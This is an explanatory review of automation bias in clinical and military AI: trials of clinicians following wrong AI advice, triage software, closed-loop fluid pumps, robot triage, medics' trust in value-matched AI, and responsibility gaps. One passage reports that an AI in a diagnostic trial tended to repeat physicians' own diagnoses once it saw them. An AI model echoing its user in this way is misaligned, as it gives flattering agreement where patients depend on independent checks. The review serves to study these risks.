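The ranked list did worst, although doctors are taught to list alternatives so that they don't settle on one diagnosis too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so readers stop considering what is missing. However, the figures for wrong diagnoses come from only four to seven cases per format, and the cases differed between formats.

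### Hiding doubtful output

If clinicians are swayed by any answer they see, a system could withhold the answers most likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 259 clinicians, who treated fictional patients based on real cases of acute respiratory failure. One group saw all the AI's predictions. The other group saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of the wrong ones. A patient could have several conditions at once, so the display might hide the prediction for pneumonia and show the one for heart failure.

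| Decisions on which the AI was wrong | Correct treatment decisions | Treated needlessly | Left untreated wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Wrong prediction shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Wrong prediction hidden | 55% | 41% | 42% |

The second column counts all decisions, the third only those for patients who did not need the treatment, and the fourth only those for patients who did. Hiding the predictions eliminated the extra needless treatment but left the extra missed treatment as high as before. The researchers note that missed treatment may be the more harmful error in this illness.

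Before starting, clinicians had to confirm they understood that the message gave no assessment of the patient. They may have taken it as a "no" anyway, much as a radiologist may take an unmarked film as reassurance. Or they may have thought more readily of the conditions named on the display.

The experiment also gave the method an unusual advantage, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. About 11% of the hidden predictions were right. A working system would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong, so it would show some wrong predictions and probably hide more right ones.

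### Who answers first

Answering before seeing the machine's answer did not help participants in the heart-sound experiment catch errors, although it should reduce anchoring. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 3 points higher than those who answered first, a difference that could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, they scored 8.9 points higher, which was statistically significant. The only study in Jackson and colleagues' review that tested the order also found better performance when the AI's answer came first.

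These results do not show that seeing the AI first helps anyone catch its errors. Both are averages, and when an AI is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more will tend to raise the average. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which delaying the AI's recommendation, or asking for a provisional answer first, made people less likely to accept it whether it was right or wrong. Answering first may therefore reduce overreliance mainly by making people follow the AI less often, even when it is right.

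*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* fits this account. Clinicians working on kidney cases rarely changed a right first answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's suggestions, though they had few right answers to begin with. They named the right diagnosis among their top three in 57.5% of cases with AI and 37.2% without it, but GPT-5 alone did so in 77.1%. The clinicians therefore failed to adopt many of the model's right answers.

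In a third arrangement, the AI criticises the clinician's own plan, as the system in the Kenyan clinics did. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), it checks the record in the background at points such as diagnosis and treatment, so the clinician does not have to stop and ask for advice.

| Order of work | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI first (Everett and colleagues) | 631 seconds per case | 85% |
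| Clinician first (Everett and colleagues) | 688 seconds per case | 82% |
| AI checks the clinician's plan (Agweyu and colleagues) | Median visit of 11 minutes, with or without AI | Better notes and plans, no clear change in treatment failure |

The 57-second difference between the first two rows was not statistically significant. It grew to 92 seconds and became significant when the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions. For a doctor who sees 30 patients a day, an extra minute or minute and a half per patient would add 30 to 45 minutes to the day. The trial can't be cleanly compared with the third arrangement, because both groups in the trial could also see the AI's criticism of their diagnoses.

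Having the software criticise a clinician's plan takes little time, but it mostly helps catch her errors rather than the machine's. If the software wrongly objects, she can weigh the objection against her own reasons. The panel in the trial by Agweyu and colleagues judged most red alerts sound, so wrong objections seem to have been uncommon. But if the software approves a bad plan, she has no reason to look again. A system that tends to agree with its user will approve too many bad plans, and the AI in the trial by Everett and colleagues tended to repeat the physician's diagnoses and next steps once it had received them (all of them in 52% of cases, compared with 24% when it had not received them).

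Emergencies may leave no time for the clinician and the AI to answer in a set order. Mastrianni and colleagues review two experiments on time pressure. In one, people saw the AI's prediction at the start, and they moved further from wrong predictions when they had more time. In the other, people decided before seeing the AI's recommendations, and they accepted more of them when they had more time. People in a hurry seem to stick with whichever answer came first, though neither experiment used experts.

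Mastrianni and colleagues also ran their own experiment with 35 emergency and surgical staff, who had limited time to decide whether injured children needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The staff made more correct decisions with a summary of the patient's data plus a recommendation than with no AI, although some recommendations were wrong. The support did not slow them down. Many had already made an initial decision when the recommendation appeared at the end of each case. If clinicians form a view that early anyway, having them answer before they see the recommendation need not take longer. The summary alone brought no significant improvement, but the experiment was too small to show that adding the recommendation caused the improvement.

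### Training

Training courses aim to improve clinicians' understanding of a machine and correct how much they trust it. The physicians in the first trial by Qazi and colleagues had taken a course, but still scored 14 points lower when given flawed advice. The physicians in the nudge trial had also taken a course, and still did better with warnings than without. Training may have helped both groups, but it did not fully protect them from the machine's errors.

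Other evidence is limited. In Jackson and colleagues' review, one study found that knowledge of AI had no effect on clinicians' performance, and another found that it worsened performance. In a third, teaching clinicians about AI did not change how much they trusted it.

Experience with decision-support tools seems more likely to help. When Jabbour and colleagues hid wrong predictions, missed treatment rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools in practice and by only 2 points among those who had. But the experienced users were older and more often physicians, and the researchers did not design the study to compare these groups.

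Courses may disappoint partly because knowing that a machine can be wrong does not help anyone recognise when it is. Clinicians might learn more from practising on a particular tool's mistakes and finding out at once whether they caught them. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot exercise in which second-year medical students attend a lecture on AI's limits and then practise on a chatbot. To find out whether such exercises work, researchers would have to randomly assign people to take them or not, test both groups on right and wrong advice, and ideally retest them some months later. The exercises would not reduce the legal risk of overriding a machine, which only changes to institutions and law could do.

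### The test a remedy has to pass

Researchers have studied some influences on clinicians far more than others. Jackson and colleagues searched the literature up to May 2025 and found 45 experiments and field studies with at least 30 clinicians each.

| Factor | Number of studies | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician's expertise | 34 | Mixed, though non-experts sometimes gained more |
| Explanations | 19 | Mixed |
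| Whether the advice was right | 13 | Wrong advice usually lowered performance |
| Attitude to AI beforehand | 11 | Clinicians with a better opinion of AI usually accepted more advice |
| Displayed certainty | 2 | Mixed |
| Order of work | 1 | Better with AI first |
| Time limits | 1 | AI made up for the harm done by hurry |
| Change over time | 1 | Clinicians followed guidelines more closely over two weeks |
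| Feedback to clinicians on their performance | 0 | Unknown |

The two most studied factors, expertise and explanations, give hospitals little guidance because hospitals cannot easily change their clinicians' expertise and the results on explanations conflict. Clinicians received feedback in some later experiments, including the one in which nurses and physicians accepted half of the wrong recommendations. But every participant received it, so these experiments cannot show what effect it had.

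Fewer than a third of the studies separated right advice from wrong, which is the first thing a test of a remedy has to do. Suppose a remedy raises the share of wrong answers that clinicians correct by Δc and lowers the share of right answers that they keep by Δa. If the machine's accuracy is p and all errors are equally harmful, the remedy is worth having only if

(1 − p)·Δc > p·Δa

In the earlier example, the machine is right in 90% of cases, and the clinician corrects 40% of its errors and keeps 95% of its right answers. A warning that led her to correct 60% of the errors would fix 20 more in every 1,000 cases. If she then kept only 93% of the right answers, she would also change 18 more of them to wrong ones, and the warning would barely help. If she kept only 92%, she would change 27 more, and patients would be better off without the warning. If the machine were right in 95% of cases,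 the warning would have to raise the share of errors she corrects by more than 19 percentage points for every point it took off the share of right answers she keeps.

A remedy must also work in ordinary practice, but only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinics. A physician who studies every coloured light in a quiet experiment may ignore most of them when the waiting room is full. She may also skip a required first answer or fill it in carelessly.

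A warning must also keep working after clinicians get used to it. They may stop noticing it within months, and they will stop looking at it if they learn that it is usually wrong. Repeated use could also help clinicians catch errors, if it teaches them which outputs to doubt. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) recommends ways to design experiments that measure such changes.

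Researchers could run such a test without putting patients at risk by mixing past cases with known answers into clinicians' daily work. The tool's output would be wrong in these cases about as often as it is in real use, and clinicians would see the correct answer as soon as they had decided. A randomly chosen half of the clinicians would have the remedy. If the tool was wrong once in 50 cases, collecting 500 decisions on wrong advice would take 25,000 readings. A hundred clinicians could complete them in a year by each reading about one extra case per working day.

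## Which machines do military medics supervise, and do they defer to them?

Armed forces are developing three main kinds of machine for medics to supervise: software that predicts which casualties will need blood or surgery, pumps that automatically adjust a casualty's fluids, and drones or robots that find and assess the wounded. Most are still prototypes, which engineers have tested on old records, laboratory rigs, pigs and actors. Nobody seems to have published an experiment on how often medics follow such a machine when it is wrong. The nearest evidence comes from medics who chose between AI systems with different priorities, and from army cadets who identified aircraft.

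### Working without a hospital

Medics who doubt a machine often can't order another test, ask a colleague or wait to see how the patient does, as a hospital doctor usually can. The US military tries to get casualties to surgery within the "golden hour" after injury. *Blood supplies, autonomous systems shape US Army's Indo-Pacific combat care plans* (Stassis, 2026) reports that this standard is hard to maintain in the Indo-Pacific, where Army medical leaders are looking for ways to prolong care in the field.

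One medic may also have many patients. In a 2026 exercise in the Philippines, medics used a wearable sensor that sent vital signs straight to their phones. According to EIN Presswire's *Soldiers test key medical technologies, forge 'constellation of care' in the Philippines*, this let them follow several casualties at once, even without a network. But a medic who follows several casualties by phone probably examines each one less, and so has less evidence of her own to check the sensor's readings against.

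When communications fail, a medic also loses the remote expert who could give her a second opinion. In a *randomized controlled trial of telementoring* (2024), caregivers in a simulated emergency with few resources completed 68% of the quality measures when a remote expert guided them and 29% when they worked alone. Their simulated patients survived in 82% of cases with guidance and 17% without it. A medic who is cut off may still have an AI system on her phone, but no expert to tell her when it is wrong.

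Medics also have less clinical training than doctors, typically months instead of years, and some new devices are for people with even less. Hepburn's *Accelerating Lifesaving Tech Through the Army’s Innovation Engine* describes a US prize challenge for sensors that would alert both medical and non-medical soldiers to life-threatening conditions. A soldier with no medical training could follow these alerts but would rarely be able to correct a mistaken one.

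These conditions probably make a machine's errors harder to catch, but that is an inference from evidence in hospitals and laboratories. Brad Fawver, an Army research psychologist, says in DVIDS's *WRAIR-West evaluates combat medic performance under stress at Bold Quest 2025* that medics make more mistakes under stress or uncertainty, and that few empirical studies of them exist.

### Software that predicts who needs blood

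MIT Lincoln Laboratory is developing Field AI Triage with military and civilian surgeons. The software predicts which casualties will need a transfusion, a chest tube or abdominal surgery. In the planned version, the medic describes the casualty aloud and a language model picks out the relevant facts. Wearable sensors add vital signs, and an app shows the predictions. The software is decision support, since the medic still chooses whom to treat and evacuate first.

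*Validation of the Field AI Triage Algorithm in Special Operations Surgical Teams* (Lagazzi, Brady and colleagues, 2026) tested the predictions on the records of 391 patients from 37 mass-casualty events, whom special operations surgical teams had treated in 2017 and 2019. The inputs were vital signs, sex, visible injuries, the cause of injury and, in some analyses, an ultrasound examination. The researchers repeatedly fitted a statistical model to four fifths of the records and tested it on the remaining fifth. Of the patients, 76 had received blood, 44 a chest tube or similar drainage, and 39 had undergone exploratory laparotomy, in which a surgeon opens the abdomen to look for injuries.

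Lagazzi and colleagues conclude that the software can predict these needs from data that are immediately available in combat. However, the records show what surgeons did, which is not always what the patient needed. Surgeons in the field often open an abdomen (a laparotomy) to find out whether anything is wrong, so the software may partly be predicting when a surgeon will be unsure. A team that was short of blood may also have given none to a patient who needed it. A medic who followed the predictions would then repeat decisions that came from earlier teams' habits and shortages. Lagazzi and colleagues acknowledge the problem with laparotomies, the small number of patients and the use of vital signs from a single moment. They plan to test the software on new patients in ambulances, trauma bays and intensive care.

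They also replaced each missing value with the median. This is a common method in research, but it could mislead a medic in the field. Suppose she cannot get a blood pressure reading because the casualty is in deep shock. Software that filled the gap with the median would treat him as having a typical pressure. She could allow for this if she remembered that the reading was missing, but with ten other casualties she might look only at the prediction.

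The DARPA Triage Challenge, a three-year competition run by the Pentagon's advanced research agency, is a better guide to accuracy. In one part, teams used the first few minutes of a trauma patient's data to predict whether the patient would need life-saving treatment in the first hours of care. They were scored on balanced accuracy, on which guessing gets 50%. This measure averages the share of patients needing the treatment whom the software flagged and the share of patients not needing it whom the software cleared.

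Pamplin reports in *DARPA Triage Challenge* that, in the challenge's second year, five of the nine teams scored above 70% at predicting the need for blood products from vital signs alone, and none scored above 80%. One team passed 80% when its software also had injury details, laboratory results and other hospital records, which a medic near the point of injury would mostly lack.

Suppose software caught 75% of the patients who needed blood and cleared 75% of those who did not. In a group of 391 patients, 76 of whom needed blood, it would flag 57 of those in need and miss 19. It would also flag 79 of the 315 who did not need blood, so more than half of its flags would be wrong. A medic with a few units of blood could not safely follow every flag, and she would have little besides the same vital signs to help her decide which flags to ignore.

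Commercial products have reached field trials. Hepburn reports that the US prize challenge drew 198 submissions, and that the Army chose six vendors to bring their sensors to an exercise in Poland in May 2026. Combat medics attached the sensors to casualties in a simulated mass-casualty event, and evaluators assessed how well the devices detected internal bleeding and other hidden conditions. The best sensors may enter a regular Army purchasing programme. In EIN Presswire's *The 68th Theater Medical Command hosts autonomous triage and treatment challenge*, a planner says soldiers' feedback helped show whether the systems gave useful information, interfered with care and would be trusted in the field. Such feedback can reveal that a device is awkward to use but, like clinicians' trust ratings, is weak evidence of whether medics would check its output.

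### A pump that sets its own rate

A casualty who has lost a lot of blood needs fluid, and someone has to keep adjusting the flow as his blood pressure changes. A closed-loop controller makes these adjustments itself. Snider, Vega and colleagues (2022), in *Supervisory Algorithm for Autonomous Hemodynamic Management Systems*, describe one from the US Army Institute of Surgical Research. It tries to bring mean arterial pressure, the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat, up to a set target:

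1. A sensor measures the arterial pressure, and the controller compares the mean with the target.
2. The controller sets an intermediate target between the two.
3. Using earlier data on how pressure rises with volume, it estimates how far the casualty's fluid volume is below the level needed, as a percentage.
4. It sets the pump rate: minimum rate + (maximum rate − minimum rate) × percentage shortfall.
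5. The pump runs until the pressure reaches the intermediate target. If this takes longer than predicted, the controller raises its correction factor for the next rate. If it takes less time, the controller lowers it.
6. The cycle repeats until the pressure reaches 99.5% of the final target.

If the pump can deliver 100 to 1,200 millilitres a minute, for example, a 50% shortfall gives a rate of 650 and a 10% shortfall gives 210, so the flow slows as the casualty approaches the target.

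The controller also checks for new bleeding. If the pressure takes at least twice as long to rise as predicted, the controller raises a "suspected hemorrhage" flag and, without human approval, runs the pump at the maximum rate until the pressure responds normally again. The rule depends only on timing, so a leaking line or one that had slipped out of the vein could trigger the same response. The pump would then deliver fluid as fast as possible to the wrong place until the medic noticed.

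The flag also misses some bleeding. In laboratory tests, it stayed on almost the whole time when the simulated casualty was losing 360 millilitres a minute, went on and off at 240, and rarely appeared at 120. At that rate, a person would lose 1.2 litres in ten minutes, about a quarter of an adult's blood. A medic who relied on the flag could miss the bleeding, which would be an omission error. The pressure might not reveal it either, because the pump would be replacing much of the lost volume. The total amount infused would be a better clue, since it would keep rising when it should have levelled off.

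Snider and colleagues put this controller and an automatic tourniquet under a third program. A person starts the system, and the program assumes that the casualty is bleeding from a limb. It tightens the tourniquet until the bleeding stops, then starts the fluid controller. It then checks every 15 seconds whether the tourniquet has loosened or the mean pressure has fallen below 85 mmHg, and restarts whichever device is needed. The program does much of the routine monitoring a medic would otherwise do, leaving her to watch for problems it was not designed to detect.

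A medic beside such a system could follow the pressure, the pump rate and the flag if a display showed them, and she could switch off the pump or clamp the line, so she has case control. But if she stops the pump, she has to manage the fluids by hand, which may take her away from other casualties. She also cannot tell from the display whether the controller's assumptions about volume and pressure fit this casualty.

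Whoever chooses the settings has much control over the system. One setting, the scaling factor, determines how strongly the controller corrects the pump's rate. When Snider and colleagues doubled it, the pump went to its maximum rate almost immediately and stayed there. They present adjusting the factor as a way to suit the user's preferred speed of treatment, but a medic who inherited someone else's setting might not know why the pump was running so fast.

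The tests used water and a silicone arm. Snider, Vega and colleagues have since used an adaptive controller of this kind on bleeding pigs. Another system, described in *Autonomous precision resuscitation during ground and air transport*, treated otherwise lethal bleeding in anaesthetised pigs, including during real journeys by road and air. Closed-loop systems have also treated people under controlled conditions. *Closed-loop- and decision-assist-guided fluid therapy of human hemorrhage* compared three ways of giving fluids to seven healthy volunteers after researchers had drawn their blood: full automation, advice to a human operator and a fixed formula. Controllers for vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by tightening the blood vessels, are less advanced. *Comparison of Controller Logics for Automating Vasopressor Administration* (Lopez, Marrero Bermudez and colleagues, 2026)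 compared ten designs on a laboratory test platform.

A casualty may need several such devices, and they can interfere with each other even if each works as designed. *Computational Analysis of Uncoordinated Physiological Closed-Loop Controlled Critical Care Devices* (Jafari Ozoumchelooei, 2026) simulated patients with two uncoordinated controllers, one for fluids and one for the anaesthetic propofol.

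| Fluid controller | Anaesthetic controller | Simulated cases that broke a safety limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Fast | 18% |
| Fast | Slow | 40% |
| Slow | Fast | 66% |
| Slow | Slow | 34% |

Fluids given quickly can dilute the anaesthetic before the other controller compensates, so the patient begins to wake. Anaesthetic given quickly can widen the blood vessels before enough fluid arrives, so blood pressure drops. The two controllers also counteracted each other. Running them together raised median propofol use by at least 75% and fluid use by at least 20% compared with running either alone. The controllers were built for the analysis, not for patients, so the percentages do not predict how often real devices would fail. But a medic who checked each device separately might find nothing wrong, because the problem comes from using them together.

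The US Army planned a small trial of how closed-loop control affects medics themselves. Nine combat medics were each to treat simulated bleeding during evacuation for 30 minutes unaided, 30 minutes with remote support from a clinician, and 30 minutes with closed-loop fluid control. The researchers intended to collect data in the summer of 2026 and publish in the autumn, but no results were known by early December.

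The planned measures include the time to reach the target pressure, the number of medical tasks completed, workload and trust. They could show whether the controller frees a medic for other tasks, but not whether she notices when it fails. Nine people would also be too few to measure precisely how often medics miss a failure. Even if the researchers planted a fault and all nine caught it, the true share of medics who would miss it could still be more than a quarter.

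### Robots that find the wounded

In the other part of the DARPA Triage Challenge, teams built drones and ground robots to find casualties and assess them from a distance. For the 2025 round, DARPA staged an aircraft crash and a night ambush with smoke. Medics joined the robots in the final, held in Texas in November 2026. RoboScout, a University of Maryland team with drones and three robot dogs, won the top prize of $1.5 million.

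Team RoboScout's robots went in first, and two medics followed five minutes later after looking at the information the robots had gathered (Herschbach, 2026, *UMD’s Team RoboScout Wins $1.5M DARPA Triage*). The medics use a tablet map with a coloured pin for each casualty that shows how urgently they need care. A robot dog estimates pulse by filming the face and measuring the tiny changes in skin colour that each heartbeat causes, and it measures breathing from the movement of the chest. The team's software combines such observations with statistics from real trauma cases to work out who should be evacuated first.

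RoboScout and its medics found every casualty the organisers had placed, while medics without robots found about half, according to Infobae's *Un equipo universitario ganó USD 1,5 millones con perros robot y drones* (2026). UA.News' *Zespół z Maryland wygrał 1,5 mln dolarów w konkursie DARPA* reports that the team also detected three casualties who at first seemed stable but were deteriorating from internal bleeding. Without the robots, these casualties might have had to wait for treatment.

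DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, said the competition had decisively proven that human-machine teams outperform the alternatives. For finding casualties, the difference is large enough to be convincing. But some of the benefit may have come from having more people, because the unaided side had only two medics, while RoboScout also had operators, who controlled its robots manually for nearly 40% of each run.

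The result also does not show how well the medics supervised the robots, because the map showed every casualty and left no omissions for them to notice. In a real disaster, robots might find 45 of 50 people, and medics who went from pin to pin could miss the other five, as mammogram readers missed cancers that the software had left unmarked. Medics might also leave a badly hurt person until last because his pin was the wrong colour. To measure these errors, the organisers would have to remove some pins or change their colours and record what the medics did.

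The DARPA Triage Challenge final was a limited test of the robots' medical judgement because most of the casualties were volunteers with painted wounds, who cannot fake an abnormal pulse. For the test of vital signs, the organisers therefore used athletes on exercise bikes and endurance athletes with resting heart rates of about 40 beats per minute, according to TecnoAndroid's *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot*. Jeremy Pamplin, who manages the challenge for DARPA, says the teams' models still need testing on data from real trauma patients. Joshua Gaus, an engineer on the winning team, warns in University of Maryland's *Robot-Assisted Triage* that robots miss things that were not in their training data, which people are good at recognising.

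A medic can often find more by hand than a robot can from a distance, and the rules of the final kept ground robots at least two metres from casualties. *When a Catastrophe Is Too Big or Dangerous* (Tucker, 2026) describes a medic at an earlier RoboScout exercise who ran to a manikin with a severed arm. As he cut away the clothes to apply a tourniquet, blood also burst from the upper thigh. A camera might easily have missed this second wound under the clothing.

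A medic who checks a casualty by hand on a battlefield may come under fire. ATRACT, a British project to build a triage drone, aims to reduce this risk by showing medics casualties' positions, injuries and vital signs. In *An AI ethics framework for a trustworthy autonomous drone system*, Lee, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) name automation bias as a risk and leave the final decision on priorities and treatment with the medic. They want the drone to make medics more aware of the situation without restricting their judgement.

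That may be hard to achieve for casualties she cannot see. If the drone's data suggest that a soldier 200 metres away is dead, the medic has authority to disagree, but she may have to cross open ground to check. Checking a machine in a hospital usually takes time, but checking this one could get her killed, so relying on the drone may be reasonable even if it is often wrong. Lee and colleagues do not plan to deploy this version of the drone, and they expect later generations to have more autonomy.

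### Would medics delegate to an AI that shares their priorities?

A PubMed search for experiments that gave military medics wrong clinical advice found none. The closest match, the study by Choudhury and colleagues, enrolled civilian nurses and physicians. A single PubMed search could miss conference papers and unpublished military reports, so such an experiment may exist.

The main behavioural research on medics and AI asks instead whether they would hand over a decision. DARPA's In the Moment programme starts from the fact that experts often disagree about triage, and tests whether people are more willing to delegate to an AI that makes such decisions as they would. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, measure four attributes of a medic's decisions:

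| Attribute | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Merit focus | How far the medic ranks patients by their moral responsibility for what happened |
| Affiliation focus | How far she puts patients closer to her own unit first |
| Personal safety | How far she puts her own safety first when triage is dangerous |
| Search or stay | How far she looks for more casualties instead of treating those she has found |

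An AI that copied the first two preferences would rank patients by blame or military unit, which raises both legal and moral problems.

Participants first made decisions in scenarios designed to reveal these attributes. The researchers then compared each participant's profile with AI decision-makers built on language models, and showed the participant decisions by a close match, a poor match, and an unadjusted baseline AI. Participants rated their trust in each AI and chose which they would rather delegate to.

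The results cover 64 military medical personnel from a larger group of mostly combat medics. Participants trusted an AI more when its decisions were closer to their own, but the correlation was only 0.22 when the match concerned one attribute and 0.23 when it concerned several. Matching accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust. But when participants had to choose between the matched AI and the baseline, they chose the matched one 85% of the time.

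These two results are compatible. A forced choice records which option someone prefers, not how strongly, so a slight but consistent preference can produce a figure like 85%. The participants also had to choose between two AI systems, even if they would rather have made every decision themselves.

*Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025), a journal article on the same question, stresses that such triage decisions often have no single right answer. This makes them suitable for studying preferences but not for measuring overreliance or underreliance, because there is no wrong answer for a person to miss.

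Matching could make real errors harder to catch. A medic is most likely to check a machine when its recommendation differs from her own judgment, which should happen less often with a matched AI. If she tends to stay too long with the first casualty she finds, an AI with the same tendency will not prompt her to move on. Matching could also make errors easier to catch, if agreement on priorities left her more attention for the medical facts. Researchers could test this by having matched and unmatched systems make the same plain mistake, such as marking a casualty with a severe bleed as able to wait, and counting how many medics correct it.

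Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) used the programme's methods in trials at two military bases in October 2025. According to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, the scenarios covered merit, affiliation, and patients' potential length and quality of life. Participants worked through them on a computer and then in virtual reality. They reviewed the decisions of a "medic" whose priorities did or did not match their own, and said whether they would delegate to that medic. They learned only afterwards that the medic was an AI.

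The trials concealed the AI, so participants thought they were judging a person. This separates the effect of shared priorities from people's attitudes to machines, but it also means the trials cannot show whether medics defer to machines. A medic who would delegate decisions to an experienced colleague might refuse to delegate them to software, or might do so more readily. Dstl's March 2026 account gives no figures for how often participants delegated.

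### Cadets who identified aircraft

One experiment gave military participants wrong advice from a machine, but the task was not medical. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were at most 25 years old and had attended university. Kahn and colleagues describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

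Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random. To measure automation bias, the researchers used only the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer against a guide.

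| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Rounds in which they switched to wrong AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rounds counted as rejecting right AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Adjusted chance of following wrong AI advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The adjusted figures are higher because they count only rounds in which the advice was wrong. They also control for practice scores, age, sex, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. On either measure, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public.

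The figures for rejecting right advice are harder to interpret, because they seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer and there was nothing to reject. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, about 524 rounds should have included AI advice, and the published percentages are out of 516. If they do include rounds of agreement, a cadet who was right, saw the AI agree and kept her answer was counted as rejecting right advice. The 44.4% would then greatly overstate underreliance and give little support to the researchers' conclusion that cadets were as reluctant as the public to accept correct advice.

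The same problem does not explain why the cadets did better when the advice was wrong. They probably started with more right answers to abandon, yet they abandoned fewer. They also paid attention to how well tested the source was, changing their answers in 8.5% of rounds when they read that it had undergone extensive testing and in 4.6% when they read that testing was still under way. The public barely distinguished between the two.

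The experiment also compared AI advice with advice from a human analyst, which the trial of AI-trained physicians did not. Cadets changed their answers in 6.5% of rounds with AI advice and 6.1% with human advice, and the public did so in 12.1% and 11.1%. Neither group's difference between AI and human advice was statistically significant. These rates combine right and wrong advice, but they suggest that on this task people responded more to receiving advice than to its coming from a machine.

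Kahn and colleagues think that military education and training in AI may explain the cadets' better judgement, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Skill at the task is another possible explanation. The public did little better than chance when practising, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. Adjusting for practice scores only partly accounts for this, because five aircraft are too few to measure anyone's skill well. The public also took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time AI had become much more familiar.

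Even if training explains the difference, it may not protect a medic from automation bias, which is most common where checking is hard. A cadet could check the AI's answer in seconds by comparing three visible features with a guide, but a medic who doubts a prediction of internal bleeding has no such guide. The experiment also did not test omission errors, because the cadets always received a recommendation before they could change an answer. Omission errors are the main danger when a pump does not flag a problem or a map lacks a pin.

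## Can a person be responsible for a machine he or she cannot control?

A supervisor can deserve blame for a machine's error if she had good reason to suspect it and a realistic chance to correct it. Many supervisors lack one or the other. Philosophers disagree about whether the people who built or bought the machine are then to blame, or whether nobody is.

Suppose a hospital buys software that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The software reads vital signs and blood tests from the electronic record and alerts the doctor when a patient's risk passes a threshold. One night, a doctor is covering 60 patients, including a man recovering from surgery who takes a beta-blocker, a drug that slows the heart. He develops sepsis, but his heart rate barely rises, so his estimated risk stays below the threshold and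 the doctor gets no alert. At 2 a.m. a nurse writes in his record that he seems confused. The doctor does not open the record until morning, and the patient dies that afternoon.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

The argument that nobody is to blame for this death has five steps:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if she had enough control to prevent it and knew enough, or should have known enough, to use that control.
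2. The doctor who supervised the alert lacked enough control or enough knowledge.
3. She therefore does not deserve blame.
4. Nobody else had enough of both, and software cannot deserve blame.
5. The death therefore leaves a responsibility gap, because someone seems to deserve blame but nobody does.

Someone who agrees that the doctor is blameless can still deny that there is a responsibility gap, since the hospital or the software company may be at fault. Most replies to the argument dispute step 4 for this reason.

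Matthias named this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). His account of control, which draws on the work of the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, requires a responsible person to know the relevant facts and be able to choose freely among suitable alternatives. The doctor had case control, since she could examine any patient and start antibiotics without waiting for an alert. But if a proper review takes ten minutes, reviewing her 60 patients takes ten hours, so she could not have reviewed them all in time. Whether she had control over this death therefore depends on whether she had a reason to choose this man for review.

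Her knowledge is therefore the harder question. She did not know he was confused, but ignorance excuses people only when it is reasonable. If doctors on that shift normally read new nursing notes every few hours, she should have known. If nurses wrote 200 notes that night and normally phoned about anything urgent, her ignorance is much easier to excuse. She also did not know that the software performs badly on patients who take beta-blockers, and she had no practical way to find out unless someone told her.

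"Responsible" has several meanings, and the argument concerns only blameworthiness.

| Kind of responsibility | What it means | Does it require fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Blameworthiness | Deserving criticism or resentment for the harm | Yes |
| Accountability | Owing an explanation of what happened and why | No |
| Liability | Owing compensation or facing a legal penalty | Sometimes |
| Duty to prevent recurrence | Having to change whatever would let the harm happen again | No |

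The doctor owes the family an explanation even if she did nothing wrong. She can do little to prevent a recurrence because she cannot change the threshold, though the hospital may be able to. Liability varies with the branch of law. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) point out in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that some forms of civil liability require only a fairly simple causal connection to the harm, while criminal responsibility usually also requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A hospital might therefore have to pay compensation for a death even if nobody deserves blame. A doctor might also become a "liability sink", held liable for other people's faults.

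### Learning machines and autonomous weapons

Matthias begins with ordinary machines. The manufacturer describes in the manual what the machine will do, and an operator who uses it as described takes control of it and therefore responsibility for it. If the machine does not behave as described, the manufacturer is responsible. A machine that keeps learning while in use upsets this arrangement because neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do.

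One of Matthias's examples is software that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images. Its designers accepted more false alarms to make missed cancers very unlikely. This was the safer choice, though a healthy person who gets a false diagnosis may suffer badly. An expert cannot check every diagnosis, because the software is meant for places without an experienced pathologist. Matthias argues that if every machine could have its own expert, nobody would need the machine. The sepsis alert raises a milder version of this problem. The hospital bought it because one doctor cannot watch 60 patients, so the hospital cannot reasonably expect the same doctor to catch everything the software misses.

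Matthias grants in a footnote that people can predict a learning machine's behaviour statistically, but he dismisses this because a statistic does not guarantee that the machine will avoid errors. This is the weak point in his argument, because responsibility does not seem to require a guarantee. A hospital that knows its alert misses a fifth of sepsis cases cannot tell which patients the alert will miss, but it can lower the threshold, add staff or warn its doctors. If the software stays the same after installation, the hospital can also measure how often the alert misses cases among its own patients.

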